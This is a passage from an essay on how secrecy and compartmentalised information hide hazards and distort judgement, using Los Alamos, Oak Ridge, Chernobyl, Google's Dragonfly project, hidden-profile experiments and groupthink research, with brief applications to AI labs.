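The talk also told the soldiers that they were helping to win a war, which could make them work harder, and what the numbers meant, which could make them work better. Feynman gives the example that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. Someone who knows this might notice an implausible result. The soldiers later found a way to correct errors without stopping the calculation. A mistake on one card spread only to its neighbors in each cycle, so they recomputed about ten cards around it while the full deck of fifty kept going. To work this out, they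 had to understand the calculation but not the war. Feynman also thought workers needed to understand the safety rules at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, where ignorance could have killed people.

Another group at Los Alamos did good work without such a talk. About 25 people, mostly women, did calculations by hand on desk machines. Lewis writes that nobody explained the purpose of the work to them, although Feynman's soldiers had been told. They kept working throughout the war on problems from across the laboratory. Their leader, Donald Flanders, kept up morale in other ways, including a comic ballet in which he played the general in charge of the atomic project. Several of the first members were married to scientists at the laboratory and may have guessed more than the soldiers could. It is impossible to know how much faster the group might have worked if they had been told the purpose.

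### Los Alamos after the missing hard drives

Half a century later, morale at Los Alamos collapsed under secrecy rules whose basic form had hardly changed. The decline began in 1999 with the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist charged with mishandling nuclear weapons data. On May 7, 2000, staff found two hard drives missing from a vault. The drives belonged to an emergency team that disables nuclear devices, and their data could have helped an enemy design a bomb. They turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier in a secure area that investigators had already searched twice, according to *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology.

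The FBI reportedly sent nearly 60 agents to the scene. Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) reported that the government planned lie-detector tests for the 28 people who could enter the vault alone and the 57 who could enter with an escort. The energy secretary also asked Howard Baker, a former Republican senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, to review what had gone wrong.

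Baker and Hamilton concluded that the Lee case, the hard-drive investigation and a recent fire at Los Alamos had together "devastated morale and productivity". Staff described crime-scene tape in their workplace and colleagues who had to testify before a grand jury. Some colleagues had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers.

New security procedures also made ordinary work harder. Gusterson, who knew people at the laboratory, said in Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) that employees now had to turn off their computers and lock their safes whenever they went to the bathroom. Baker and Hamilton found that, as a result, some staff could not run programs that took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Rules changed often, sometimes in response to pressure from Congress or the press, and managers did not ask the people affected whether the rules made sense.

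This suggests that enforcement did more damage than secrecy. Scientists at Los Alamos had worked with classified information since 1943, so secrecy alone can't explain a sudden fall in morale in 1999 and 2000. The investigations, the threat of prison and the changing procedures were new. Baker and Hamilton's recommendations also left the laboratory's secrecy in place. They suggested encrypting data, recording who entered the vaults and limiting sensitive files to people with a clear need to know. They also wanted to end the "zero tolerance" policy on security mistakes and to consult staff before changing the rules.

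Their main argument was that punishment can undermine security, because people who think an honest mistake might put them in prison stop volunteering information about mistakes, and managers then can't fix the causes. One employee said that a regional office had encouraged staff to report more violations three or four years earlier. Reports rose, and then officials "started coming after us". Another had once been willing to work with the security office but was now too scared to talk to anyone.

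Fear may have delayed the report that the drives were missing. Staff noticed the loss on May 7, and the rules required a report to senior managers within eight hours, but the managers did not hear of it until June 1. Baker and Hamilton listed fear among the conditions that made a mistake by the team unsurprising, but they did not establish that it caused the delay. Some employees said they had not considered the drives missing until they had checked whether another laboratory had borrowed them, but their laboratory's managers rejected this explanation.

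The evidence on morale is vivid but not very systematic. Baker and Hamilton interviewed dozens of people and sent out a questionnaire, but the staff comments come from two round-table meetings, held on the same day, with people from the units closest to the scandal. They had no earlier measure of morale for comparison and could not separate the effect of the investigations from that of the fire.

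Claims about resignations need even more care. One employee said that the emphasis on punishment had driven away half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. But those three years began before either scandal, and *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2000) attributed the exodus from the main computer-science group to better pay in the private sector. It also reported that more people were turning down job offers from the laboratory, which could reflect the bad publicity, the higher pay elsewhere or both.

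A second episode suggests that enforcement can hurt morale even when nobody has lost a secret. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos, Peter Nanos, stopped almost all work after two classified disks seemed to disappear. A month later, reports circulated that the disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The laboratory still fired four people and punished eight others over the supposed breach and a separate safety violation. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reported that many scientists were bitter about how Nanos had handled both. Some of the punishments may have been fair, since the safety violation was a separate matter. But after a shutdown over disks that probably never existed, staff would have learned that admitting even an inventory mistake could be dangerous.

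### Lie detectors and the fear of losing a clearance

Before the drives disappeared, the Energy Department had begun to require polygraph tests for key laboratory staff. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as pulse and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. Scientists at Los Alamos strongly opposed the tests on philosophical and scientific grounds. Baker and Hamilton left it to a study by the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether any gain in security was worth the risk of driving scientists away.

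Honest employees might object because the test could flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose that one of the 85 people with access to the vault had taken the drives, and that the test wrongly flagged one honest person in ten. It would flag about eight innocent people and at most one guilty person. Screening a whole workforce makes the problem worse, because spies are rare. If a laboratory tested 5,000 people, five of them spies, the same error rate would put about 500 innocent employees under suspicion. These error rates are only an illustration, but when nearly everyone is honest, even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly honest people. A false result would be frightening at a laboratory where colleagues were already hiring lawyers.

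Fear of losing the clearance their job requires may also keep people from getting help. An employee at a weapons laboratory who becomes depressed may worry that seeing a therapist will raise doubts about their reliability. They also can't tell an ordinary therapist about the classified part of what is troubling them. Worry about their clearance could deter people even if treatment alone hardly ever leads to the loss of one, because that loss could end their career and they may not know how small the risk is. Managers might then see little demand for counseling and conclude that their staff are coping well.

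## Hazards missed when each person knows only a part

Secrecy can hide a hazard even from staff who are calm, loyal and unafraid. In the AI engineer's case, two teams each had half of the information needed to judge the logging fault. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied similar problems by giving members of a group different facts and testing whether the group combines them.

### Why groups overlook facts that only one member knows

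Psychologists call such a problem a hidden profile, because its best answer appears only when members combine facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example with three people and two options. Seven facts favor the first option, four favor the second, and all eleven are equally convincing. Applied to three engineers who must decide whether to delay a product or launch it, the example looks like this:

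| | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 3 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to delay | D1, D2, D3 | D1, D4, D5 | D1, D6, D7 | 7 reasons |
| Reasons to launch | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L1, L2, L3, L4 | 4 reasons |
| Better option on these facts | Launch | Launch | Launch | Delay |

Suppose three engineers are deciding whether to launch. They all know the same four reasons to launch, and each knows three reasons to delay, so all three arrive at the meeting ready to launch. If they shared everything they knew, each would hear four new reasons to delay and no new reason to launch.

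Stasser and Titus predicted that real groups would often fail to do this, for two reasons. First, a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to everyone in a group of four has a 76 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact only one member knows. Second, people more easily remember facts that support the option they already prefer, and they feel that others expect them to argue for it.

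To test the prediction, Stasser and Titus asked groups of four psychology students to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. ("Best" means only that the candidate had more of the qualities that other students had rated as desirable beforehand.) Some groups received complete descriptions. In others, each member read only two of the best candidate's good points but all four bad ones, and all four of the main rival's good points but only one bad one. Together, the four members still had every fact.

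Of the 18 groups with complete descriptions, 15 (83 percent) chose the best candidate, compared with only 7 of the 38 groups with divided information (18 percent). Discussion mostly strengthened the views people already held. In the groups whose information favored a single rival, the share of members who preferred that rival rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after.

Groups with divided information did no better when their members disagreed from the start. In some of these groups, the researchers gave two members descriptions that favored one rival and the other two descriptions that favored another, hoping that the argument would bring out more facts. Across the experiment, 52 of 56 groups chose a candidate who had started with the most support or tied for it. In all seven of the successful groups with divided information, at least two of the four members happened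 to favor the best candidate from the start.

The students had no expertise and little at stake, and they had to argue from memory because the researchers collected the descriptions before the discussion, whereas engineers can bring their documents to a meeting. But later studies have found the same problem often enough that it is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research, in which groups tended to discuss shared facts more readily than facts that only one member knew. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports that, in that analysis, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with full information. That would be a large drop whether "eight times" refers to probabilities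 or to odds. If groups with full information succeed 80 percent of the time, the others would succeed 10 percent of the time if it refers to probabilities and 33 percent if it refers to odds.

Groups of three to six people did better when Sharika and colleagues gave them a similar task, choosing a new member of a university faculty. Of the 44 groups analyzed, 23 found the right candidate. The researchers had told participants that only one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, and they let them take notes. Groups may search harder for unshared facts if they believe that a correct answer exists, an idea that *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested by having students discuss a murder mystery. The members of each of Sharika's groups said they did not know one another beforehand, so it is hard to blame the 21 failures on groupthink,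 the tendency of a cohesive group to value agreement over testing its assumptions.

Better discussion may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Participants still hardly ever identified the best candidate, apparently because they judged the new facts in light of the view they had already formed. If this happens at work, lifting a restriction after six months may do less good than never imposing it, because staff will already have made up their minds.

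Outside these puzzles, teams that share more information also tend to perform better. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's combined analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, found this link under every condition it compared. Part of the link may exist because teams that are doing well find it easier to talk.

### From free discussion to a ban on talking

The groups in these experiments sat in one room with a shared question to answer, and nobody would punish them for speaking. Stasser and Titus had even warned participants that other members might have information they lacked. An engineer restricted by an access list has none of these advantages and may not know that another team holds a relevant fact. The experimental groups still missed most hidden profiles, and groups barred from talking should miss more.

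But the experiments can't establish how often secrecy hides a hazard, because the researchers arranged the facts to mislead. When facts are scattered at random, most people's partial information favors the same option as the full set, and a group can reach the right answer without sharing what its members know. Stasser and Titus illustrate this with a version of their example in which each member knows three facts favoring the better option and two favoring the worse one.

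Secrecy rules could accidentally mislead employees by leaving each of them with most of the reassuring facts and few of the worrying ones. A company will usually tell everyone about a model's good test scores and its launch date, since these help people plan. A strange result in one team's logs is more likely to stay with that team, particularly if it would reveal how the company trains its models.

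### A simple model of a hazard that nobody can see

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how quickly access limits can hide a hazard.

Suppose an engineer can spot a hazard only by knowing two facts, A and B, such as the logging fault and the training change. Each of a company's 50 engineers has a 10 percent chance of knowing A and an independent 10 percent chance of knowing B, so the chance that a given engineer knows both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The chance that nobody knows both is (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 61 percent. The company will probably miss the hazard, even though about five people know each fact.

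If the engineers pool everything they know, the group has both facts when at least one engineer knows A and at least one, perhaps a different one, knows B. The chance that at least one engineer knows A is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995, and the chance for B is the same. Multiplying the two gives a 99 percent chance that the group has both facts.

If the company keeps the restrictions but adds one reviewer who may read everything and who spots the link half the time, it misses the hazard only when no engineer knows both facts and the reviewer also fails. The probability of this is 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.30. The reviewer halves the risk without the other 50 people learning anything new.

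These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Arrangement | Chance that the company misses the hazard |
|---|---|
| Original case | 61% |
| Each fact reaches 20% of engineers instead of 10% | 13% |
| Seeing the hazard takes three facts instead of two | 95% |
| Half of the engineers who know A also know B | 8% |
| An engineer who knows both facts makes the connection only half the time | 78% |
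| Nobody is allowed to know both facts | 100% |
| One reviewer sees everything and spots the link half the time | 30% |
| All 50 engineers pool their facts and always make the connection | 1% |

The least realistic assumption is probably that knowing A has nothing to do with knowing B. Engineers on related projects usually learn related things, which can make the risk far lower, as in the fourth row. A company that puts related projects in the same compartment gets much of this benefit without giving anyone broad access. But if the company deliberately keeps two teams apart, there may never be anyone who knows both facts, and hiring more engineers for either team will not help. Compartments are therefore most likely to hide hazards that arise between distant projects.

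The 1 percent for pooling is too optimistic. It holds only if a group with both facts mentions and connects them, which most of the groups studied by Stasser and Titus failed to do. The reviewer's 50 percent is a guess. A reviewer covering hundreds of projects might catch only one hidden link in ten, and the chance of a miss would then be 54 percent, hardly better than with no reviewer.

Another assumption of the model is that anyone who sees a hazard reports it and that somebody acts on the report. In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether people did not know a fact or knew it and did nothing.

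### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was preparing to separate uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the far more common uranium-238. The Army kept the plant apart from Los Alamos. Feynman recalled that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them did not know what they were doing at all.

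The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the hazard while investigating an unrelated problem. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, although Los Alamos had sent instructions. Segrè insisted on going to Oak Ridge to find out why, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep all information about Los Alamos in one place. When he finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, a solution of uranium in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and when they said they saw no reason not to, he asked whether it might explode.

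Army officials had considered this danger but underestimated it. They knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are much more effective at keeping a chain reaction going. According to Feynman, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction in water, and the radiation would kill people nearby.

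Oppenheimer then had Segrè go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Feynman, who led one of the groups, took the results to Oak Ridge. He found that Segrè had noticed a large batch of boxes in one room but not another batch on the other side of the wall, which neutrons could pass through.

The remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added, as Oppenheimer had instructed, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel agreed, and the staff set up small groups to do their own calculations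 and began to redesign the plant.

Secrecy deserves much of the blame in this case. What Feynman explained at Oak Ridge was elementary at Los Alamos, but the Army's rules kept it from the people who needed it. The same rules kept the physicists from seeing the tanks. The case closely resembles the model because the people who knew about slow neutrons and the people who knew about the tanks were at different sites, and the first person to know both saw the danger at once.

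But the Army's ignorance also mattered, because the officials who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know did not understand the hazard and so could not have recognized that the plant needed the information. A need-to-know rule depends on the judgment of the person who applies it, and that person can be wrong in good faith. Without the measurement errors, the visit might have come much later.

Feynman is the only source for this story here and also its hero, and his figures for the computing group seem to exaggerate his success. The plant had made only tiny amounts of uranium-235 when Segrè visited, and the accident Feynman feared did not happen, so nobody can check how close it was. The main point requires only that people who would handle the uranium had not learned what made it dangerous.

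### The warnings before Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Reactors of the same design had already shown warning signs. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traces what happened to those warnings.

The design had two serious flaws. First, in some conditions, when more of the cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up, which produced more heat and more steam. The second flaw was in the rods that operators lowered into the reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below them. Lowering one of these rods from its fully raised position first pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, which briefly sped up the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could begin with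 a surge of power.

In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant indicated that a local power surge could damage this type of reactor. New operating limits followed. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, explained in NEI Magazine that they concerned the reactivity margin, a measure of how much control-rod absorption remained in the reactor. Staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue if the margin fell below the equivalent of 26 rods, and had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15.

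Chernobyl's staff received the limits but apparently not the reason for them. According to Dyatlov, staff there and at other plants thought the limits were meant to help keep power evenly spread through the reactor. He shared responsibility for operating the reactor and so had an interest in blaming others, but the outside experts in the IAEA group agreed that operators did not know a low margin also made the steam effect much stronger. The group concluded that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident because the organizations running the plants communicated poorly with each other.

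The flaw in the rods was discovered separately, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. This time the chief designer told the other plants with such reactors about the effect and promised to change the design, but neither that change nor the recommended changes to operating instructions were made. People widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

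On the night of the accident, nearly all of these conditions arose together. The operators could not reach the planned power for their test, so they decided on the spot to run it at less than a third of that level. They had pulled almost all the rods out. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, so the operators probably did not know the margin at the critical moment. Lowering the rods probably helped cause the final surge, though the IAEA group was not certain what started it.

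In its main conclusions, the IAEA group blamed poor communication, weak regulation, bad design, and operators who ran an improvised test, and did not attribute all of this to Soviet secrecy. An organization can also fail to pass on a lesson because nobody has the job of doing so, and the people who never hear it can't tell that apart from secrecy. Secrecy may have contributed to the silence about Leningrad, but it can't explain why nobody fixed the rods after the designer had told the plants about them.

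The clearest sign of concealment came after the explosion, at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, where Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely and did not reveal the problem with the rods. Some foreign analysts then found that the steam effect alone could not easily reproduce the surge the Soviets had described, and proposed the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987. Concealment after the accident could not have caused it, but the episode showed that outsiders with incomplete data could find a flaw that insiders had stopped pursuing. The IAEA group argued that independent review before the accident would surely have exposed the design's defects.

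Operators at Chernobyl had a rule but not the reason for it, much as the colonel at Oak Ridge had wanted for his staff. Such a rule can work in the situations its writer foresaw. When the test went wrong, the operators had to judge for themselves which limits mattered, and they thought this rule was about keeping power evenly spread in the reactor.

### Reviewers kept out of Google's Dragonfly project

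Some people who worked on Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, have accused the company's executives of something close to withholding safety information from staff to avoid their objections. Nobody seems to have withheld it for that reason at Oak Ridge or Chernobyl. Dragonfly would have blocked broad categories of information about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018).

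Google often kept new products quiet before launch, but The Intercept reported that the secrecy around Dragonfly was unheard of at the company and that executives threatened to fire employees who spoke out (Gallagher, 2019). Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer with 14 years at Google, worked on the project for several months in 2017 and raised concerns about it. Four people who worked on Dragonfly, including Zunger, told Gallagher that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, did not think the concerns justified a change of course. They said Beaumont and other executives then shut members of the security and privacy team out of key meetings and tried to sideline a review of how the plan might contribute to human rights abuses.

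In December 2018, The Intercept (2018) described a second dispute, over access to data from the Chinese website 265.com. Again, the privacy team had reportedly not received important information. Zunger said that Beaumont did not think the security, privacy and legal teams "should be able to question his product decisions".

Google rejected the charge. In a statement carried by Tech Insider (2018), it said that it would not launch any product without a full, final privacy review, that Dragonfly had never reached that stage, and that "we never short circuit the process". Google executive Caesar Sengupta wrote on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security" and praised Beaumont's integrity. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, pointed out that Sengupta had not mentioned his own leading role in the project.

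Google's statement and the four people's account are partly compatible, since the company could have required a final review and still kept reviewers out of earlier meetings. Those meetings matter because a team can easily change a design at the start, whereas a reviewer who first sees it near launch has to ask people to undo months of work. Experiments by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt suggest that by then the team may also judge every objection by whether it fits the plan. But Sengupta's denial contradicts the four, and three of them were anonymous, so readers can't judge what those three saw firsthand or whether they had grievances.

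If the four are right, the executives used secrecy mainly to keep people from challenging the plan. Business Insider's *Google's Dragonfly execs didn't take written notes and isolated internal teams* attributed their behavior to worry about opposition from employees. Zunger had already seen the risk and described it to the person in charge, so dividing up the information did not keep this hazard from being seen. The harm came from the executives' alleged unwillingness to be challenged, and restricting access helped them avoid challenges. Telling more engineers about the project might have produced more objections, but Beaumont could have overruled those too.

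Secrecy could still have hidden other problems. Privacy reviewers know things that a product team doesn't, such as how the authorities might use stored search records to identify a dissident, but they need the product team to tell them what it plans to store. Keeping the reviewers out of meetings would separate the two kinds of knowledge, as secrecy between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge did, and would remove the one person in the model who could see everything. Google never launched Dragonfly, so nobody can know whether a final review would have caught what the earlier meetings missed.

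## How closed groups judge evidence

Four people who worked on Dragonfly said that an engineer had explained the project's risks to the executive in charge, and that it made no difference. A group can receive a warning and still misjudge it. Secrecy could make this more likely by leaving nobody to contradict the group, or by making its members trust their own information too much. The evidence for both effects is mixed, and some closed groups judge very well.

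### Janis's theory of groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis asked how President Kennedy and his very able advisers could have approved the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. The CIA had trained about 1,400 Cuban exiles to land there, hoping they would set off a revolt against Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated and captured them within two days.

Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plan realistically. They suppress their doubts without meaning to because they have adopted the group's norms, not because they fear punishment. Janis thought this tendency grew as the group became closer.

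Groupthink theory has three stages: conditions, symptoms and results. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) list the conditions in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*. Groupthink is most likely when a group is close-knit and cut off from experts, searches little for information, has a leader who pushes one option, and is under stress with little hope of finding a better option. Secrecy matters mainly because it cuts the group off from experts. It might also bring members closer together, since they share something that others aren't allowed to know.

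Janis then described eight symptoms, mostly with examples from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Feeling invulnerable | Kennedy's group believed it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Explaining away warnings | In 1964 some of President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks; if it failed, another four weeks would do |
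| Assuming the group is moral | Senator Fulbright spoke against the invasion, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotyping opponents | The group assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once |
| Self-censorship | The White House aide Arthur Schlesinger objected strongly in a memo but said little in meetings |
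| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense held widely differing assumptions about the plan |
| "Mindguards" who block bad news | The president's brother Robert told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further |

In the last stage, the group considers only a few options, often two. It does not reconsider its first choice when new risks appear, makes little use of experts in its own organization, and has no plan for setbacks.

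### Who was missing from the Bay of Pigs decision

Three officials outside Kennedy's group learned of the plan and objected: the undersecretary of state, the head of the US Information Agency and the State Department's intelligence chief. According to Janis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on their objections. In an open policy dispute they could have found other ways to make their case, so secrecy made it easier for one man to block them. But secrecy can't explain why Schlesinger, who knew the plan and attended the meetings, said so little.

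An internal CIA investigation provides better evidence that security rules shut out useful experts. Kirkpatrick's *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) drew on interviews with about 125 CIA employees. By the spring of 1961, the invasion plan depended on the belief that a landing would trigger an uprising. A small intelligence unit inside the section preparing the invasion assessed this belief, and Kirkpatrick thought nobody could expect its officers to be fully objective.

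The project also had a separate intelligence section, but its chief could not enter the war room, for security reasons, and had no clearance for photographic intelligence. In the final weeks, the section was not allowed to check the invasion planners' incoming cables for useful intelligence. The agency's most senior review committee never examined the project. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says in its summary of the survey that the CIA had no intelligence evidence that large numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders.

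The secrecy kept information from some of the CIA's own analysts but did much less to keep the plan from Castro. Four months before the landing, Cuban agents filed a detailed report on the CIA's training base in Guatemala, including an estimate of 48 bombers.

Trying to hide the American role also made the plan riskier. To make the operation look like a Cuban revolt, the planners wanted to fly aircraft from captured Cuban soil, so they moved the landing to a site with a suitable airfield. The original site was closer to mountains where the exiles could have fought on as guerrillas if the landing failed.

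A month after the invasion, Schlesinger told Kennedy in a memo that nobody had been responsible for raising every objection and that "the case against the operation was never fully stated". *JFK wanted to splinter CIA 'into a thousand pieces'* (Kornbluh, 2025) describes the memo, in which Schlesinger also complained that the State Department had been kept completely in the dark. That can't be true of the whole department, because Rusk took part in the decision and Kirkpatrick reports that the project's officers regularly consulted the department on political matters, but it may be true of most of its specialists.

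Secrecy was only one of the causes. The government's failure to recognize how large an operation it would take to overthrow Castro came first in the December 1961 *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone*. Lack of access also doesn't explain all of the missing scrutiny. The CIA's senior adviser on clandestine operations heard at least twice that the project was perilously mismanaged and declined to get involved.

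Kirkpatrick's survey is not neutral either. An article in War on the Rocks argues that he had little interest in the Bay of Pigs itself and used it as ammunition in a much larger power struggle. Richard Bissell, the deputy director who ran the operation, argued in his rebuttal, *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell*, that any judgment should weigh the project's accomplishments against its deficiencies, and pointed to the people and cargo it had smuggled into Cuba.

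Janis developed his theory without this survey. The CIA's director had most of its 20 copies burned, and the National Security Archive got it declassified only in the late 1990s. In 1998, the psychologist Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newly declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the group's wish for harmony and understated the role of politics. In his view, Kennedy judged the options mainly by how much they would hurt him politically.

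Kennedy's group also appears to have lacked an important fact. History News Network's *The Two Stories About the Bay of Pigs You Never Heard* reports that CIA aides had judged the project's goal "unachievable" and that there is no evidence Bissell told Kennedy. If Janis is right, a leader who invites dissent could have prevented the mistake, but if Kramer is right, Kennedy might have listened to the dissenters and gone ahead anyway. If the CIA withheld its own doubts, franker discussion among the advisers would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about those doubts.

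### Tests of the theory

Janis built his theory of groupthink from a handful of famous decisions, which he chose already knowing how they had turned out. Other researchers have had trouble confirming the theory. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and none showed the full sequence from the theory's conditions to its symptoms to bad decisions. Rose (2011) found in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* that researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

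The evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies along with analyses of historical decisions.

| Condition | Laboratory studies | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Weak support or none | Poor predictor of groupthink |
| Leader who pushes one option | Fairly consistent support | Among the best predictors |
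| Poor decision procedures | Some support | Good predictor when combined with other faults of organization |
| Group cut off from outsiders | One study, with mixed results | Among the best predictors in an analysis of eight decisions |

Janis considered closeness the most important condition, but the evidence for this is poor. In several experiments, members of close groups held back less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. The leader's behavior had a clearer effect. In one experiment, groups whose leaders pushed an option brought up fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions.

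Researchers have hardly tested isolation, the condition that matters most for secrecy. In the only laboratory study of it that Esser found, isolated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, as Janis would predict. But they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, the opposite of what he would predict. The historical result is also weak support because it rests on eight decisions, of which seven are Janis's own cases and the eighth is part of one of them.

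Esser also disagrees with Turner and Pratkanis about whether groupthink leads to bad decisions in the laboratory. Turner and Pratkanis cite a 1984 experiment that Esser helped run as finding no harm. Esser explains that the planned comparison showed no effect, but when the researchers regrouped the participants by how close they said they felt, very close groups without good procedures made the worst decisions. A result found by regrouping the data afterwards is more likely to be a fluke than one from a planned comparison.

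The analysis of eight decisions also casts doubt on Janis's explanation of the silence. Janis thought Kennedy's advisers had mostly persuaded themselves, but the psychologist Clark McCauley concluded that some went along in public without being persuaded. Schlesinger fits McCauley's description, since he later reproached himself for keeping quiet. The difference matters because a leader can discover hidden disagreement by asking people privately, but not if they have sincerely talked themselves out of their doubts.

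### Why secret information can seem better

People may also misjudge secret information without group pressure. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) argue in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people treat secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first of three experiments, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

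In the second, they rated policy documents from the State Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. According to the researchers' description, quoted in *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), the two documents were real and took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets. The researchers randomly chose which one to describe as previously classified, so differences in the documents' quality could not explain the result. On a scale from 1 to 11, secret information scored 7.46 on average and public information 6.93, according to *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013). The gap is about a twentieth of the scale, which could tip a close decision but would rarely outweigh a clear difference in quality.

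The third experiment is the most relevant to oversight. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) quotes the researchers' finding that people judged others' decisions more favorably when those decisions were based on secret information. A reviewer who hears that a team has seen restricted evidence may therefore approve its decision too easily. At an AI lab, a board might defer to an internal test result it would have questioned in a published paper.

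A commenter on Richey's post objected that trusting secret information is a mistake only if it is less likely to be accurate. The commenter signed as Dick Heuer, the name of a CIA veteran known for his work on the psychology of analysis. Kristan Wheaton, who teaches intelligence analysis, replied that the participants had rated the same information more highly when told it was secret. Both have a point. If secret reports are better on average, the secrecy label is useful to a reader who has no time to check them. Once someone has read the report and knows its source, the label should add much less. It also becomes less informative as an organization classifies more of its ordinary material.

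It is unclear how far this applies to professionals, because the participants were making hypothetical decisions. National Intelligence University (2023) notes that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified to open sources, and that this sometimes reduces accuracy. But agencies can have other reasons for that preference, including pride in information only they can collect.

People don't approve of secrecy in general. In a survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that respondents disliked secret negotiations, especially when governments held them to avoid criticism at home. These respondents were judging the decision to keep a secret, whereas Travers and colleagues asked people to judge the information itself. Someone may object to a closed meeting and still be impressed by the information that comes out of it.

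### When people with access stop listening

Daniel Ellsberg, the defense analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that access to secrets changes how people treat those without it. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, he recalls warning Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become national security adviser and receive clearances far above top secret. Ellsberg told him that he would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written for years without this information, and that he would soon think everyone who lacked it was a fool.

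After that, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would find it hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. Whenever an expert spoke, he would wonder what the expert would say if he knew the secrets, and would stop weighing what the expert did say. He would also be busy hiding what he knew, so he would spend each conversation managing the other person. It would take him a few years to see how limited the secret information was and how often it was wrong.

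The warning is one man's recollection, published more than 30 years later, but it describes a plausible mistake. An official who reads an intercepted message may learn what a foreign minister said yesterday, but a historian of the country who hasn't read it could still be right about how its people would respond to an invasion. The person with access has to ask whether the secret is relevant to the point in dispute, and often it isn't.

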